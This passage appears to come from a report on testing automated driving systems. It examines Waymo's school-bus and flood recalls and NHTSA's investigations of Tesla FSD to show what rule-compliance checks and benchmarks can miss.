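Waymo's robotaxis show how a system can appear to follow a rule and then break it. All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The cars were programmed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. While a car was waiting, the software could determine that it was in the school bus's way and move it on to clear the path. The two rules conflicted, as in the hardest DriveCombo questions, and the software gave priority to the wrong one.

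A checker that only tests whether the car stopped, like the stop-sign checker described earlier, would have missed many of these violations. To catch them, it would have to test whether the car stayed stopped until the bus withdrew its stop arm.

The feature that caused the violations already existed, but they began only after an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A pass therefore applies only to the software version tested, and an update to a different component can invalidate it.

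Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, had separately counted 19 violations. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the update had made the cars better than human drivers at this task. By then, the district had reported a 20th violation, which happened after the fix, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

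Another case occurred on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Because a person made the mistake, a test of the driving software alone might not have revealed it. To measure how often the whole service breaks the rule, an evaluator has to include the remote staff in the test.

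Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop, so "better than human drivers" can be a low standard for obeying the law, at least on that street. It is also much weaker than the UN and British standards, which refer to competent drivers.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

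Neither statement gives a violation rate, but they do show that the violations didn't stop after the fix. The fault had existed for about two months before the fix, and nearly a year has passed since, so there could be more incidents after it even if each encounter had become much safer. Waymo's clean record since March is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a car can break the rule without getting a citation. If Waymo published how many stopped school buses its cars had met since March, and video confirmed that the cars had obeyed the rule every time, anyone could calculate an upper bound on the violation rate. With 3,000 such encounters, it would be about 0.1%.

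### Slowing down for a flood

Waymo's second relevant recall concerns weather. SFist, a San Francisco news site, reports that on 20 April 2026 an empty car in San Antonio drove into a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit and ended up in a creek. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles. The car had detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down. It would have passed a test of perception, and it might also have passed a multiple-choice question in which "slow down" was the cautious answer.

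While it worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Restricting where a system operates is a sensible response to a failed weather test, but an evaluator then has to test whether the restriction takes effect before the car reaches the water.

These recalls can't show how well benchmark scores predict behaviour on the road, because Waymo's system appears to have no published score on any of the benchmarks. The system is also more than a VLM. It uses cameras, lidar, radar, detailed maps and, in some situations, advice from people.

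### The investigations of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The new UN rules don't cover such systems. NHTSA has two open investigations of FSD, one about traffic law and one about poor visibility.

The traffic-law investigation began on 7 October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists violations such as driving through red lights. In December, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), about how FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. The investigation still appears to be preliminary, and NHTSA has not announced an upgrade or closure.

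NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, a step it must take before it can seek a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD, which relies only on cameras, didn't detect that its view was impaired or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

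Part of NHTSA's letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, could serve as a specification for a better weather test. The agency asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long the system takes to detect that visibility has dropped and then to warn the driver. Current VLM benchmarks report almost none of this. At the wet junction, such figures would show whether the car could recognise the stop sign while it still had room to brake.

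The letter treats ordinary rain and darkness differently because wipers and headlights may be enough to deal with them, so the investigation may not show how well FSD copes with a wet road at night.

NHTSA is reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petition concerns about 1,000 vehicles, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*. As of October 2026, the agency had not decided whether to open an investigation.
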